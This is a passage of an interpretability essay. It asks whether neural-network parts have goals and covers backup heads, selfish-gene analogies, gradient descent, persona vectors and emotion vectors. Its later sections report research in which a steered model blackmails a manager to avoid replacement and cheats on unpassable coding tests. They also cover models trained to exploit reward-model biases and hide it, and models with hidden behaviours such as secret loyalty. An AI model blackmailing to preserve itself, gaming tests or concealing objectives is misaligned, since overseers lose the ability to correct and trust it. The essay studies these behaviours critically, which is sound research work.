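where q is 1 if the primary part is present and 0 if it is absent, and b is 1 as long as the backup is present. The backup's contribution is therefore 1 − q. Their proof needs only the values 0 and 1, but if q can also take values in between, 1 − q is a straight line. In the terms of the dose law, with λ in place of q, this backup has own = 1 and γ = −1. It contributes nothing in the intact network because the two terms cancel. A part can therefore be completely dormant and have a fixed gain at the same time.

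The data from Gong and colleagues also fit the dose law. They weakened the name-movers in four equal steps and measured the size of the backups' outputs relative to the intact model. It rose from 1.000 to 1.038, 1.077, 1.114 and 1.150. These increases are almost equal, with no sign of a threshold at which the backups begin to respond. "Waking up" describes this gradual change poorly, especially in heads that were already contributing. "Counterweight" is also misleading if it suggests that these heads already opposed the right name in the intact model. A negative gain only means that they contribute less when the name-movers are stronger.

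The findings on individual heads conflict. Gong and colleagues use head 10.6 as their example of a dormant backup, because its direct contribution to the margin rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when the name-movers are removed. In Ahmad and colleagues' main analysis, the same head is one of the two that hardly respond. Gong and colleagues removed three name-movers and measured direct contributions, whereas Ahmad and colleagues varied two name-movers and measured total effects. When Ahmad and colleagues used a different reference point for the intact model, all ten heads passed their test, including 10.6. Applying both measures after the same intervention would show whether this head is a backup.

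### Observations that would count for a purpose

A defender of purpose could reply that a fixed gain doesn't show whether a part has a purpose. Many heating controllers supply heat in proportion to how far the room is below the set temperature. Their gain is fixed too, yet engineers say that they keep the room warm. Whether such a description fits depends on where the controller gets its information. It measures the temperature it is supposed to correct, so it stops heating when the room is warm enough, even if the sun warmed it. A backup head gets its information from earlier layers and, like the copy-suppression head, gets no feedback from later ones within a single pass. It would therefore add its full contribution even if a later part would restore the answer anyway. Rushing and Nanda found occasional overcorrections, which one would expect from such parts, although they could have other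 causes.

Observations of self-repair therefore differ greatly in what they say about purpose.

| Observation | Weight as evidence of purpose |
|---|---|
| The output survives the removal of a part | None, since redundancy, erasure and rescaling all produce this |
| Another part contributes more after the removal | None without further tests, since a fixed negative gain predicts it |
| The response begins only below a certain signal strength | Slight |
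| The part responds to equal losses of the right answer from unrelated causes | Considerable |
| The part stops responding when something else has already restored the answer | Considerable |
| The network reaches the same output by new routes as researchers block the old ones | Considerable, if the routes vary with the obstacle |

A threshold would be weak evidence of purpose. It would rule out a fixed gain and show that the part does one thing in normal conditions and another after a failure. But a fuse also has a threshold, as does a single neuron that outputs zero until its input passes a certain value. Researchers would also have to look for the threshold in individual sentences, because averages can hide it.

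It should be possible to test whether the backups respond to the state of the answer by removing the name-movers and then raising the score of "Mary" by the lost amount in some other way, before the backups act. If the backups work towards the right answer, they should return to their original contributions. If they only respond to the missing name-mover signal, they should still contribute more than they originally did, and the margin should end up higher than in the intact model. An earlier part can predict a word most directly by writing the vector that the final matrix uses for that word. McDougall and colleagues found that the presence of this vector in the residual stream has little effect on self-repair overall. This suggests that the backups probably don't depend much on whether the right name is already ahead.

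New routes to the right answer would be better evidence of purpose than a threshold. The backups are a second route to "Mary", but they were partly in use before the damage, and the combined removal shows that the network has no equally good third route. If researchers blocked the name-movers, then the backups, then whatever replaced them, and the model still found the right name each time by a different method suited to what was left, "it keeps the right name on top" would predict the results better than a list of gains, which would need a new entry after every experiment. Nobody has reported this for GPT-2 Small. On current evidence, "the backups take over when the name-movers fail" is acceptable shorthand for a contribution that grows as the name-movers' signal weakens, but it is no reason to expect the backups to compensate for other kinds of failure.

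## Whether training can breed parts with goals of their own

Self-repair gives little reason to think that a network's parts have purposes, but training might still produce parts that do. Natural selection has produced genes that spread even though they harm the animals that carry them. Some researchers have asked whether training could likewise produce parts that favour themselves even when this worsens the network's performance.

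### Selection among parts in biology

A gene usually spreads by helping the whole organism reproduce, but some genes spread in other ways. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) describes males of the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* that carry a variant X chromosome with "sperm killer" genes. These genes disrupt sperm production so that the male makes no sperm with a Y chromosome. He has far fewer viable sperm as a result, but all of them carry the variant.

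An example with invented numbers shows why the variant can spread. An ordinary male fathers 100 offspring, 50 of which inherit his X chromosome. A male with the variant fathers only 80, but all of them inherit his X chromosome, so the chromosome gets 60% more copies even though the fly has a fifth fewer offspring. Biologists call such genes selfish genetic elements. Okasha, citing a 2006 book by Burt and Trivers, says that many species have some conflict of this kind, though organisms have evolved mechanisms that mostly suppress it.

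These cases matter to Okasha because they limit when biologists can describe an organism as having goals. Wanting and trying belong to the whole organism, even though its traits have functions. Biologists can say that a swallow flies south because it wants to escape the cold only if its traits evolved because they contribute to a single goal, the swallow's own reproductive success. Okasha calls this condition unity of purpose. The fly meets it only partly, because its mating behaviour serves its reproduction but its lack of Y-bearing sperm does not. An ant infected with a liver fluke also meets it only partly. The ant climbs a blade of grass every evening and stays there, which makes it more likely that a sheep will eat it and the parasite will complete its life cycle.

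Wilson, reviewing Okasha's 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* under the same title, objects that unity comes in degrees and that people with conflicting aims are still agents. In some flowering plants, mitochondrial genes cause male sterility, and Wilson suggests that one could just as well describe such a plant as tolerating those genes. Unity of purpose is therefore a poor guide to exactly when we should switch from talking about the organism's goals to talking about its genes' goals.

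Wilson also reports Okasha's view that genes are not goal-directed and do not behave flexibly. A sperm-killer gene has a goal only in the sense that one of its effects explains why it spread. If something blocked that effect, the gene would not adjust to produce it another way. So even if training favoured some parts of a network at the expense of the whole, this would not show that those parts pursue goals.

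### What gradient descent does instead

Selection among genes requires copies that differ and that reach the next generation at different rates, even within one organism. Ordinary training has no equivalent. Gradient descent, the method behind nearly all large networks, repeatedly adjusts a single network to lower its loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. At each step, every weight w changes by the rule

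new w = w − η · (slope of the loss with respect to w),

where η is the step size. The parts do not make copies of themselves, and every weight in the network at one step is still there at the next.

All the parts therefore change according to the same standard, which resembles the single goal in Okasha's condition. They can still have opposite effects, like the muscles that bend and straighten an arm. The copy-suppression head in GPT-2 Small lowers the score of a name that other heads raise, even though the same loss shaped all of them.

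Parts can compete during training, because what one part learns leaves less for the others to learn. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen derived this in *The Neural Race Reduction* (2022) for networks of linear paths that researchers can switch on or off for each input. The signal that trains a path depends on how its input relates to the correct output, minus what all the paths to that output already supply. Separate paths to the same output therefore affect each other's training only through the remaining error.

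#### Two paths and one error

A small example shows how one part can come to dominate in this way. Two paths must produce outputs p₁ and p₂ that sum to 1. Each output is the product of two equal weights, and the loss is half the square of the remaining error, e = 1 − p₁ − p₂. With very small steps, each path grows at the rate

growth of p = 2 · e · p.

Each path grows at a rate proportional to its strength p, because changing one weight in a path has more effect when the other weight is large. If the paths start at 0.01 and 0.001, the first always grows ten times as fast, so it stays ten times as strong. Growth stops when the outputs sum to 1, at about 0.91 and 0.09.

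The stronger path does nothing to preserve its larger share of the output. If the target changed from 1 to 0.5, the paths would shrink to about 0.45 and 0.05, so the stronger one would shrink by ten times as much. If someone reset the stronger path to 0.001 after training, the other would grow to about 0.99 and continue to produce most of the output.

Deeper paths widen the early lead. If each path is the product of L equal weights, its strength p grows at the rate L · e · p^(2 − 2/L). The table gives the final strengths for the same starting values.

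| Weights in each path | Stronger path | Weaker path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5045 | 0.4955 |
| 2 | 0.9091 | 0.0909 |
| 3 | 0.9961 | 0.0039 |
| 10 | 0.9988 | 0.0012 |

When each path has one weight, the two grow by equal amounts and finish almost level, but when each has ten, the weaker path barely grows. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found a similar effect of depth. When one of two paths was temporarily handicapped early in training, the other then learned more of the feature they shared, and this effect increased as depth rose from 2 layers to 13.

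How much one path dominates also depends on the step size, which the researcher chooses. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (Kim and Lee, 2026) shows that when paths have more than two layers, a solution in which one path produces all the output lies in a narrow valley of the loss, which large steps overshoot. For two paths of 20 layers and a target of 1, gradient descent can settle there only if the step size is below 0.1. The valley is wider where the paths share the output equally, and gradient descent can settle there with step sizes of up to about 0.19. At step sizes between these values, training first favours one path, then starts to oscillate. The oscillations shift some of the output to the other path, so the dominant path can lose much of its lead. Kim and Lee saw the same change in a small nonlinear network.

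A path can also win because it is useful to many tasks. Saxe and colleagues considered networks that connect several kinds of input to several kinds of output, with each pairing counted as a task. Ten of each gives 100 tasks. A hidden layer shared by all the tasks learns from all 100, so it improves faster than a path that serves only one. In networks with small initial weights, the shared solution reliably won once training covered about 40% of the pairings, and the networks could then handle pairings they had never trained on. The researchers had fixed which paths were open for each task, so the result does not conflict with the finding that an ordinary LSTM learned addition twice. But it shows that competition in training can favour parts that serve the whole task better, whereas a sperm-killer gene spreads despite harming its carrier.

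### The case for self-favouring parts

Wentworth (2020) argues in *Demons in Imperfect Search* that a search can produce patterns that exploit its weaknesses. Gradient descent uses only the slope at its current position, like a ball rolling downhill. If some bumps in the landscape steer the ball towards places where similar bumps are taller, the ball will tend to follow whichever bumps steer it most effectively, and may end up between high walls with much lower ground nearby. Wentworth calls such a self-reinforcing pattern a demon. His examples outside computing include genes that bias their own inheritance, and managers who change how a company judges its managers so that looking good matters more than profit.

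It is hard to distinguish a demon from an ordinary local minimum, a point from which every small move leads uphill. In the comments on *Demons in Imperfect Search*, Wentworth argues that a demon requires competition between bumps, so that the search ends up with the most effective bumps rather than the first it encounters. He says he has no good mathematical description of when this happens. Another commenter objects that a self-reinforcing loop is not by itself an optimiser, which is also a reason not to attribute a goal to it.

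A reader of the essay tried the idea on a mathematical function, with no neural network involved. The function to minimise was

L = −x₀ + ε · (x₁·h₁ + x₂·h₂ + … + x₁₆·h₁₆),

where ε is a small number and each h is a pattern of repeating hills and valleys made from five random waves. The easiest way to lower L is to increase x₀. But the hills in pattern 7, for instance, get taller as x₇ grows, so if they happen to deflect the search towards larger values of x₇, they will deflect it more strongly later. In one run of 5,000 steps, x₀ rose steadily for about 2,500 steps while the other values wandered. A combination of patterns then grew rapidly, and after about 4,000 steps x₀ had almost stopped rising.

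The simulation shows that a self-reinforcing pattern can stall gradient descent, but not that such patterns are likely in a network, because the feedback is built into the function. Each pattern is multiplied by a value that the pattern itself can push upwards. It is also unclear whether the patterns competed, since a search that got caught on the first suitable ridge would produce much the same graphs. Even a real demon would be a feature of the loss landscape, which describes how the loss varies with all the weights. Calling it a part of the network would also require finding a neuron, head or circuit that corresponds to it.

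*Open question* (Christiano, 2018) describes a different way for a part to acquire a goal. People who search for an algorithm that has predicted well in the past may find one that pursues a goal of its own and predicts well only because the search keeps good predictors. In new conditions, it might make predictions that serve its goal instead. Christiano did not know whether this was a real problem, and asked whether the smallest circuit for a task would be free of such "daemons". It might be, because a separate goal seems to need extra computation, which the smallest circuit would leave out. But pursuing a goal can take less computation than storing a rule for every case, so even the smallest circuit might have a goal.

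Christiano's daemon would survive training because it performs well, whereas the sperm-killer gene spreads even though it harms the fly. A part like the daemon is therefore more plausible in a network than one like the gene, since gradient descent does not select against a goal that lowers the loss.

Shard theory, which describes values as learned influences that are active in some contexts, also relies on parts that help during training. On its account, reinforcement strengthens whatever computations led to a reward. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the update to the score of the action just taken is proportional to

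R · (1 − π),

where R is the reward and π is the probability that the network gave to that action. A part that made a rewarded move more probable grows stronger, so the network makes the move more often and has more opportunities to strengthen the same part. With a reward of 10, the update is proportional to 5 when π is 0.5 and to only 0.1 when π is 0.99. The loop therefore slows down as the move becomes certain, and a second part that favours the same move then has little left to learn. This is again competition through what remains to be learned.

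Reinforcement of this kind can produce influences that the designers did not intend, such as the maze network's tendency to head for the top right. Such an influence might count as a drive if it passed the tests for one. But this tendency became strong by helping the mouse earn rewards, so it is not an example of a part that gained strength in a way that harmed the network.

### The case against

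Gradient descent corrects a part that raises the loss by changing, in a single step, the weights inside the part, the weights that bring information to it, the weights that carry its output away and the later components that use the output. Each changes according to its own effect on the loss, so gradient descent can change any piece of the part that affects the output through steps that gradients can pass through. Natural selection has no comparable way to edit a sperm-killer gene. It depends on mutations that happen to suppress the gene or remove its advantage.

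In its basic form, gradient descent also uses only the current slope of the loss. If a part is harmful now, its usefulness earlier in training or in the future does not offset that harm.

Suppose the rest of the network already gives the right answer and the two-weight path adds an unwanted amount p. Gradient descent then shrinks p at the rate 2p². In the time units of the earlier formula, p takes 4.5 units to fall from 1 to 0.1, and 49.5 units to fall from 1 to 0.01. So the less harm a part does, the more slowly gradient descent weakens it. Many researchers also use weight decay, a steady pull on all weights towards zero, which would help to remove what is left.

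This is a strong argument against network equivalents of sperm-killer genes, but it does not apply to every part with a goal. Training lowers the average loss, so a part such as the copy-suppression head can keep doing harm on some inputs if it helps enough on others. Gradients also don't change a part that has no effect on the training examples, even if it might affect other inputs. And if a part's goal lowers the loss, gradients strengthen it.

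Real training is less exact than the argument assumes, since it estimates the loss from small batches of examples and makes other approximations. The argument is also stronger for training on a fixed dataset than for reinforcement learning, where the data depend on what the network does. Harmful parts could therefore persist for some time by accident, but the claim that they tend to preserve themselves would need separate evidence.

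### Competition that researchers have observed

Some networks fit their training examples early but become accurate on new ones only much later, a pattern known as grokking. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) explains one case as a competition between two parts of a network. Each input was a list of 40 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the correct answer was the product of three of them. The network had 1,000 neurons and had to learn from 1,000 examples which three numbers mattered.

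To find the neurons that controlled the output, Merrill and colleagues removed those with the smallest incoming weights while the network's answers stayed the same. Early in training, the answers depended on a large part of the network, but after the change they depended on only 6 neurons in three of the five runs and 8 in the other two. The weights of these neurons were similar in size to the rest until shortly before the change, then grew rapidly while most of the others shrank.

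Weight decay explains much of this without assuming that any part favours itself. Once both groups of neurons can fit the training examples, the penalty on large weights favours the solution with smaller weights. Merrill and colleagues attribute the change to this penalty, which begins to matter when there is almost no error left to reduce. "Competition" is a reasonable word for one group replacing the other, but the small group weakened the large one only by making it unnecessary. Training also did not find the smallest possible solution, since a network with 4 neurons can compute the same product and none of the five runs produced one.

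Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found a more complicated relationship in a transformer with two layers, each with eight attention heads. The model received two labeled images of different handwritten characters and then had to label a third image of one of those characters. It could copy the label from the matching example, which is in-context learning. It could also learn during training which label each character always had, and then pick that label from the two it was given.

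Swapping the labels shows which strategy a model is using. Suppose character X always has label 24 in training and Y always has label 25. The researchers then show the model X with label 25 and Y with label 24, and ask for X's label. A model that copies from the matching example outputs 25, while one that relies on memory outputs 24. Early in training, the model mostly copied. Both strategies were present between roughly 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and the model gradually came to rely mainly on memory.

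The strategies shared most of their second layer. When Singh and colleagues gave earlier versions of the model the second-layer weights from the end of training, its behaviour hardly changed at any stage after the initial learning. The model switched strategies because the first-layer heads stopped attending to the previous item and began attending to the current one. The researchers also concluded that copying emerged quickly in this model only because the slower strategy was helping to build the second layer. They call this mixture of competition and cooperation "coopetition", a term from game theory.

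This makes it awkward to treat the strategies as two subagents. The same second-layer heads served copying at one stage and memory at another, so it would make little sense to assign them to either subagent. The outcome also depended on the training data. Copying persisted when the third image was identical to one of the examples instead of another drawing of the same character, even though copying's supposed goal had not changed.

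Researchers could look more directly for self-favouring parts by saving copies of a network throughout training. For each copy, they would make all the weights in one part slightly smaller and measure the average training loss, including any penalty on large weights. If the loss falls, exact gradient descent with small steps should shrink that part. A part that kept growing anyway would be worth investigating, although large steps or noise from small batches could also explain the growth. Removing the part completely would be a worse test because later components will have adapted to it, so the loss may rise even if slightly weakening the part would lower it. If the growth had no such ordinary explanation, the part would resemble a sperm-killer gene, but researchers would still need to test separately whether it had a goal.

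## Reading character traits and goals into features of language models

Gradient descent strengthens whatever lowers the loss, and this can include features that make a language model malicious, flattering or fearful. People readily describe such features as if they had characters of their own. Suppose strengthening a certain direction in a model's activations makes its replies spiteful. The direction could belong to a subagent, a part of the model that itself prefers to hurt people. It could be a trait variable, a quantity that affects how spitefully the whole model behaves. Or it could represent a kind of character, which the model uses to predict what spiteful people say, whether or not the model is playing a spiteful character itself.

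### Finding a direction and testing it

The simplest way to find such a direction is to compare two sets of texts:

v = (average activations on text that shows the trait) − (average activations on text that does not).

Chen and colleagues called the results "persona vectors" in 2025. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) follows their procedure for two traits, hallucination and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The model answers questions under contrasting instructions, a judge decides which answers show the trait, and the subtraction gives one vector for each layer.

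Intentional words enter when a trait is defined, before anyone has looked inside the model. *Steering at the Source* (2026) defines "evil" as seeking to harm people "out of malice and hatred", and describes a hallucinating model as one that "tries to fabricate facts" to seem knowledgeable. The vector built from each definition separates text that fits it from text that doesn't, but may contain nothing that corresponds to malice or trying. The vector also picks up any other difference between the two sets of text, so if the cruel answers are shorter, the "evil" vector will partly be a vector for brevity.

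With a sparse autoencoder, researchers get the features first and then name them by reading the texts that activate them most.

Researchers test a direction by steering with it, as Mini and colleagues did with the cheese vector. Adding the direction should strengthen the trait, and subtracting it should weaken the trait. Any large change to a model's activations can disturb it, so *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compares each vector with ten random ones of the same strength. Even a convincing result does not show that v is the only correct direction. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) cites a proof by Venkatesh and Kurapath that steering vectors are not uniquely identifiable.

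### Emergent misalignment and the "toxic persona"

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on a smaller set of examples. The examples were programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes this effect from a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to drop its restrictions, because the model may still refuse directly harmful requests.

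Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect after fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. When someone asked the model trained on bad car advice for ten quick ways to make money, it listed robbing a bank first. The researchers then looked for what had changed inside the models.

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the activations of the GPT-4o base model.
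2. They measured each feature's average activation on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and selected 1,000 features that had become more active.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these, and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
4. They subtracted the same ten from the misaligned models.
5. They read the texts that activated each feature most strongly.

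The researchers chose the ten features for their effect on the original model, so the size of that effect partly reflects the selection. The subtraction is a more independent test, and it reduced misalignment in models fine-tuned on several datasets.

The most effective of the ten, number 10, responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering with it makes GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature and interpret it as a simulated character with consistent traits rather than a single trait. Their best evidence comes from jailbreaks. In some, the user tells the model to play an unrestrained character. In others, the user tries a different trick, such as claiming to be doing historical research. The feature's peak activation was higher for a prompt of the first kind than for one of the second 93% of the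 time. A feature for harmful requests in general should not separate them so well, although the role-playing prompts may also contain more toxic language.

Some reasoning models, which write out their thoughts before answering, mentioned a "bad boy persona" or similar characters in those thoughts after reinforcement learning that rewarded incorrect answers. The reward was a single number, so the models could not have copied these characters from examples. Wang and colleagues suggest that training drew on something the models already represented.

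They also showed why training would strengthen the feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o, with no other change, lowered the loss on every dataset of incorrect advice and raised it on almost every dataset of correct advice. The feature also affects answers to unrelated questions because villains give bad advice on many subjects. Ordinary gradient descent explains this, so there is no need to suppose that a part of the model promotes itself.

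Other results count against reading the toxic persona feature as a small malicious agent. Steering with it led to more illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors, though an agent that wanted to harm users would have an obvious use for false information. Steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce more factual errors. The toxic persona feature also became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the models still scored 0% for misalignment. Wang and colleagues see this as a useful early warning, but it also means that the feature's activity does not itself measure how maliciously a model behaves.

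"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" makes a stronger claim in its title than in its text, which describes the account as plausible and the relationship between features and behaviour as poorly understood.

#### Where the persona comes from

Later work supports the idea that fine-tuning strengthens something already present in the model. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four open-weight models. Steering individual features made up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, and returned misaligned models almost to their original rates of misalignment. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

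A direction extracted from an already misaligned model could be a result of the misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) avoids this problem by extracting a small set of directions before any harmful fine-tuning. It tests them against random sets of the same size. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment is uneven across questions, which a single general level of malice would not explain very well. They also found that a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning help to predict how badly it will answer afterwards.

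*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers a rival account, in which harmful fine-tuning may damage a model's ability to keep different characters apart instead of shifting the assistant towards a harmful one. To distinguish these accounts, the paper proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while also training it to keep answering questionnaires as each character did before. If the assistant still became harmful, the shift could happen without this damage. Neither account requires a component of the model that wants to do harm.

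### Emotion vectors

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for directions that correspond to emotions in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They chose 171 emotion words, among them "spiteful", "desperate" and "calm". For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that way, without using the word. They calculated the vector for each emotion by taking the average activation on its stories and subtracting the average over all the emotions. To remove unrelated influences, they also took out the main directions along which activations vary in neutral text.

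They then steered the model in a test where an AI assistant learns from company emails that another system will soon replace it, and that the manager responsible is having an affair. They used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognises such tests so readily that it doesn't blackmail anyone. The steering strength was 0.05, or 5% of the typical length of the activation vector.

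| Steering | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| "Desperate" added | 72% |
| "Desperate" subtracted | 0% |
| "Calm" added | 0% |
| "Calm" subtracted | 66% |

In programming tasks that no honest solution could pass, going from strongly subtracting the "desperate" vector to strongly adding it raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%. The vectors affect what the model does, and not just by disturbing it, because adding "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common.

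Sofroniew and colleagues found that the model uses the same emotion vectors for the user, the assistant and fictional characters, and that a vector usually reflects the emotion relevant to the next few words. The "desperate" vector should therefore not be taken for a desperate part of the model. In an unsteered run of a similar test, it became much more active when the model read an email in which the manager, himself desperate, begged a colleague to keep his affair private. The "terrified" vector rose when a cheerful user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous dose, although neither the user nor the assistant had expressed any fear. The researchers also looked for a signal that stays on as long as a character is in a given emotional state, and did not find a convincing one. They add that the model could still recover such a state from earlier text when needed.

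A vector's effect therefore depends on where in the text it is active. It gives the model information about another person when it is active on that person's email, and helps set the tone of the reply when it is active at the start of the assistant's turn. The vectors' values during a reply correlated at 0.87 with their values just before it, and at 0.59 with their values at the end of the user's message. In another experiment, the researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and steered only on the words that named some of them. Adding the "blissful" vector raised those activities by 212 points on the Elo scale used in chess, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. We would expect this if the vectors changed how favourably the model viewed the activities, although a change in the model's own mood might have a similar effect.

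One could test this more directly by adding the "desperate" vector only at the words of the manager's email. If the vector describes whoever the text is about, the assistant should treat the manager as more desperate, perhaps with sympathy. If it represents a trait of the model, the assistant should become more desperate itself.

Strengthening an emotion did not always produce more of the same behaviour. Blackmail was most common when "angry" was applied at moderate strength and declined at higher strengths, because a very angry assistant told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. A drive to blackmail would not have led the assistant to give up its leverage, but anger often leads people to defeat their own aims, and the model had learned from text about people.

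Sofroniew and colleagues call these effects "functional emotions", meaning behaviour modelled on how people act when they have an emotion and produced by the model's representations of that emotion. They repeatedly say that this doesn't imply any experience of emotion. They are less guarded in their case studies, where they write, for example, that the vector "reveals the underlying urgency" behind a politely worded threat. The experiments support a plainer statement, that the vector was active while the model wrote the threat and that strengthening it makes threats more common.

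### Looking for a hidden objective

The features described so far affect a model's manner and its willingness to do harm. Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model something closer to a goal by training it to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. A reward model is a separate network that scores answers during training in place of human raters, and it may, for instance, overrate answers that contain a compliment. According to *Open source replication of the auditing game model organism*, four human teams then investigated the model. Anthropic later repeated the training on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in three stages.

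1. The model learned from invented documents that describe 52 biases of reward models.
2. Further training favoured answers that exploited those biases.
3. More training taught it to resist questions about what it was doing.

Wang and colleagues report that some teams in the original exercise used sparse autoencoders to identify the behaviour and trace it to the training data. The method succeeded, but using a feature to find an objective is different from finding the part of the model that holds it. A feature that responds to text about reward models could lead an investigator to the objective even if the feature only carried information. Anthropic writes that the replicated model has "internalized" its objective, based on how the behaviour carries over to new cases, so the claim is about the whole model.

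If a part of the model held the objective, removing it should stop the model from exploiting all the biases, including those it had learned about but never been trained to exploit, while leaving it able to answer questions about them. If researchers then taught the model about a new bias, restoring the part should make the model exploit that one too. A part whose removal affected only a few biases would be a habit, and one whose removal erased what the model knew about them would be a store of facts.

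Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models in a similar way, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent then used different tools to try to find each model's behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it used ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% when another model wrote many text openings for the target to continue. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit. The researchers warn that an agent can fail to use good evidence from a tool, so the small benefit doesn't show that the autoencoders' features lacked the information.

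The way the models were trained gives more evidence of what they learned. All 56 play a fictional AI system called PRISM-4. For half of them, the researchers supplied no examples of the behaviour at this stage, only 40,000 documents reporting that PRISM-4 had shown it in tests. These documents were enough to make a model behave that way when told that it was PRISM-4, so the model acted on information about a character when it played that character.

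Before they were trained not to confess, many of the models readily described their hidden behaviours, and Sheshadri and colleagues take this to suggest that the models are "aware" of them. A simpler explanation for a model trained on 40,000 descriptions of PRISM-4 is that it repeated those descriptions. The inference to awareness is stronger for the models trained only on examples.

### Which reading fits best

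| Reading of the feature | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Subagent | It changes its output when its effects change, or finds other means when something blocks it | Steering doesn't test this |
| Trait variable | Raising it changes the model's own conduct in much the same way across situations | Large effects in both directions, but uneven across questions |
| Representation of a kind of character or state | It is active when the model reads about such people, and affects the assistant when the model writes the assistant's words | Both are true of the toxic persona feature and the emotion vectors |

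A direction can't be a subagent by itself, because it does not compute anything. Other components write a value along it, and later ones read that value. A subagent would have to include some of those components, and calling them a subagent would require evidence that together they behave like an agent. Some theorists model opposed personas as agents that combine into one, but such a model describes the network's outputs and does not show that any single direction is an agent.

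The other two readings are compatible. A feature can represent a kind of character and also act as a trait variable while the model writes the assistant's part, much as a novelist's knowledge of how villains talk shapes the dialogue without making the novelist a villain. *Playing Devil's Advocate* gives some support to this combination, since vectors made from roles the model had played reduced sycophancy about as well as a vector made specifically for sycophancy. The mixture may differ between models. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, behaviours that look like ordinary persona directions in one model work more like safety policies in another.

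### From "makes the model spiteful" to "is spiteful"

The usual mistake is to describe a cause as if it had the traits of its effect. Someone finds that increasing a feature's activation makes the model act spitefully, labels it the "spite feature", and soon writes that the feature is spiteful or wants revenge. But a feature can cause spiteful behavior without being spiteful, just as alcohol can make people aggressive without having any motives itself.

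Wang and colleagues' list shows why it is unsafe to attribute a character trait to a feature based on its effects. One of the ten features that most increased misalignment responds to reflective writing in the first person, and another responds to fiction of many kinds. Their effects make these features look "evil", but there is nothing evil about the texts that activate them. They may increase misalignment by moving the model away from the assistant's usual voice.

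Grading prompts can also encourage people to read character traits into a model. Wang and colleagues asked a grader model to rate "how evil the model is" from 1 to 5, and they mentioned malicious intent in their definition of misalignment. But they gave the grader only a question and an answer, so a high score means the answer reads like something a person with bad intentions would write. A good rewording of a claim about a model's character includes what the researchers changed, whose behaviour it affected and how they measured it.

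| Overstatement | Wording that keeps the finding |
|---|---|
| "This feature is spiteful" | "Adding this direction makes the assistant's replies more spiteful, as rated by a grader" |
| "The 'desperate' vector wants to avoid replacement" | "Adding the vector raised the rate of blackmail in one test from 22% to 72%" |
| "Training removed the model's spite" | "After training as an assistant, the 'spiteful' vector was less active just before replies to a set of test prompts" |
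| "A villain inside GPT-4o took over" | "Bad advice strengthened features that also respond to villains' speech, and subtracting them reduced malicious answers" |

The longer versions are also easier to check. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) steers models in simple economic games and separately measures how strongly a grader thinks the reply expresses the trait, how active the vector is, and what the model chooses, such as how much money it gives away. If steering with a "generous" vector made a model talk warmly about sharing but give away no more money, it would be true that the feature makes the model sound generous but false that it makes the model generous.

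## From the drives of parts to the goals of the whole

Even if some part of a network passed the tests for having a drive, we wouldn't know what the network as a whole aims at. That depends on how the part's influence combines with that of the other parts. Two friends who choose a restaurant together may end up at one that neither would have picked alone. Similarly, a network that adds up the contributions of its parts can aim at something that none of them aims at individually.

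### How influences combine

The simplest way for influences to combine is addition, because a network's score for each possible output is a sum. In this invented example, two parts score three actions.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part A | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Part B | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Sum | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Sum with part A three times as strong | 9 | 8 | 3 |

The network prefers the middle, which is neither part's first choice. If part A becomes three times as strong, the network prefers the left. So the network's preference depends on the parts' first choices, how they score their second choices, and their relative strength.

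In gating, one part's output is multiplied by another's, so a part has no effect when its gate is zero. A researcher who removes the part while its gate is zero will see no change, and may wrongly conclude that the part does nothing.

In suppression, one part reduces the activity of another before that activity reaches the output. Removing the suppressing part can therefore bring out behaviour that the network rarely shows. Parts can also take turns controlling the output, depending on the context. This might happen in the mouse that goes to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others. Taking turns is often a form of gating in which the context determines which gates are open.

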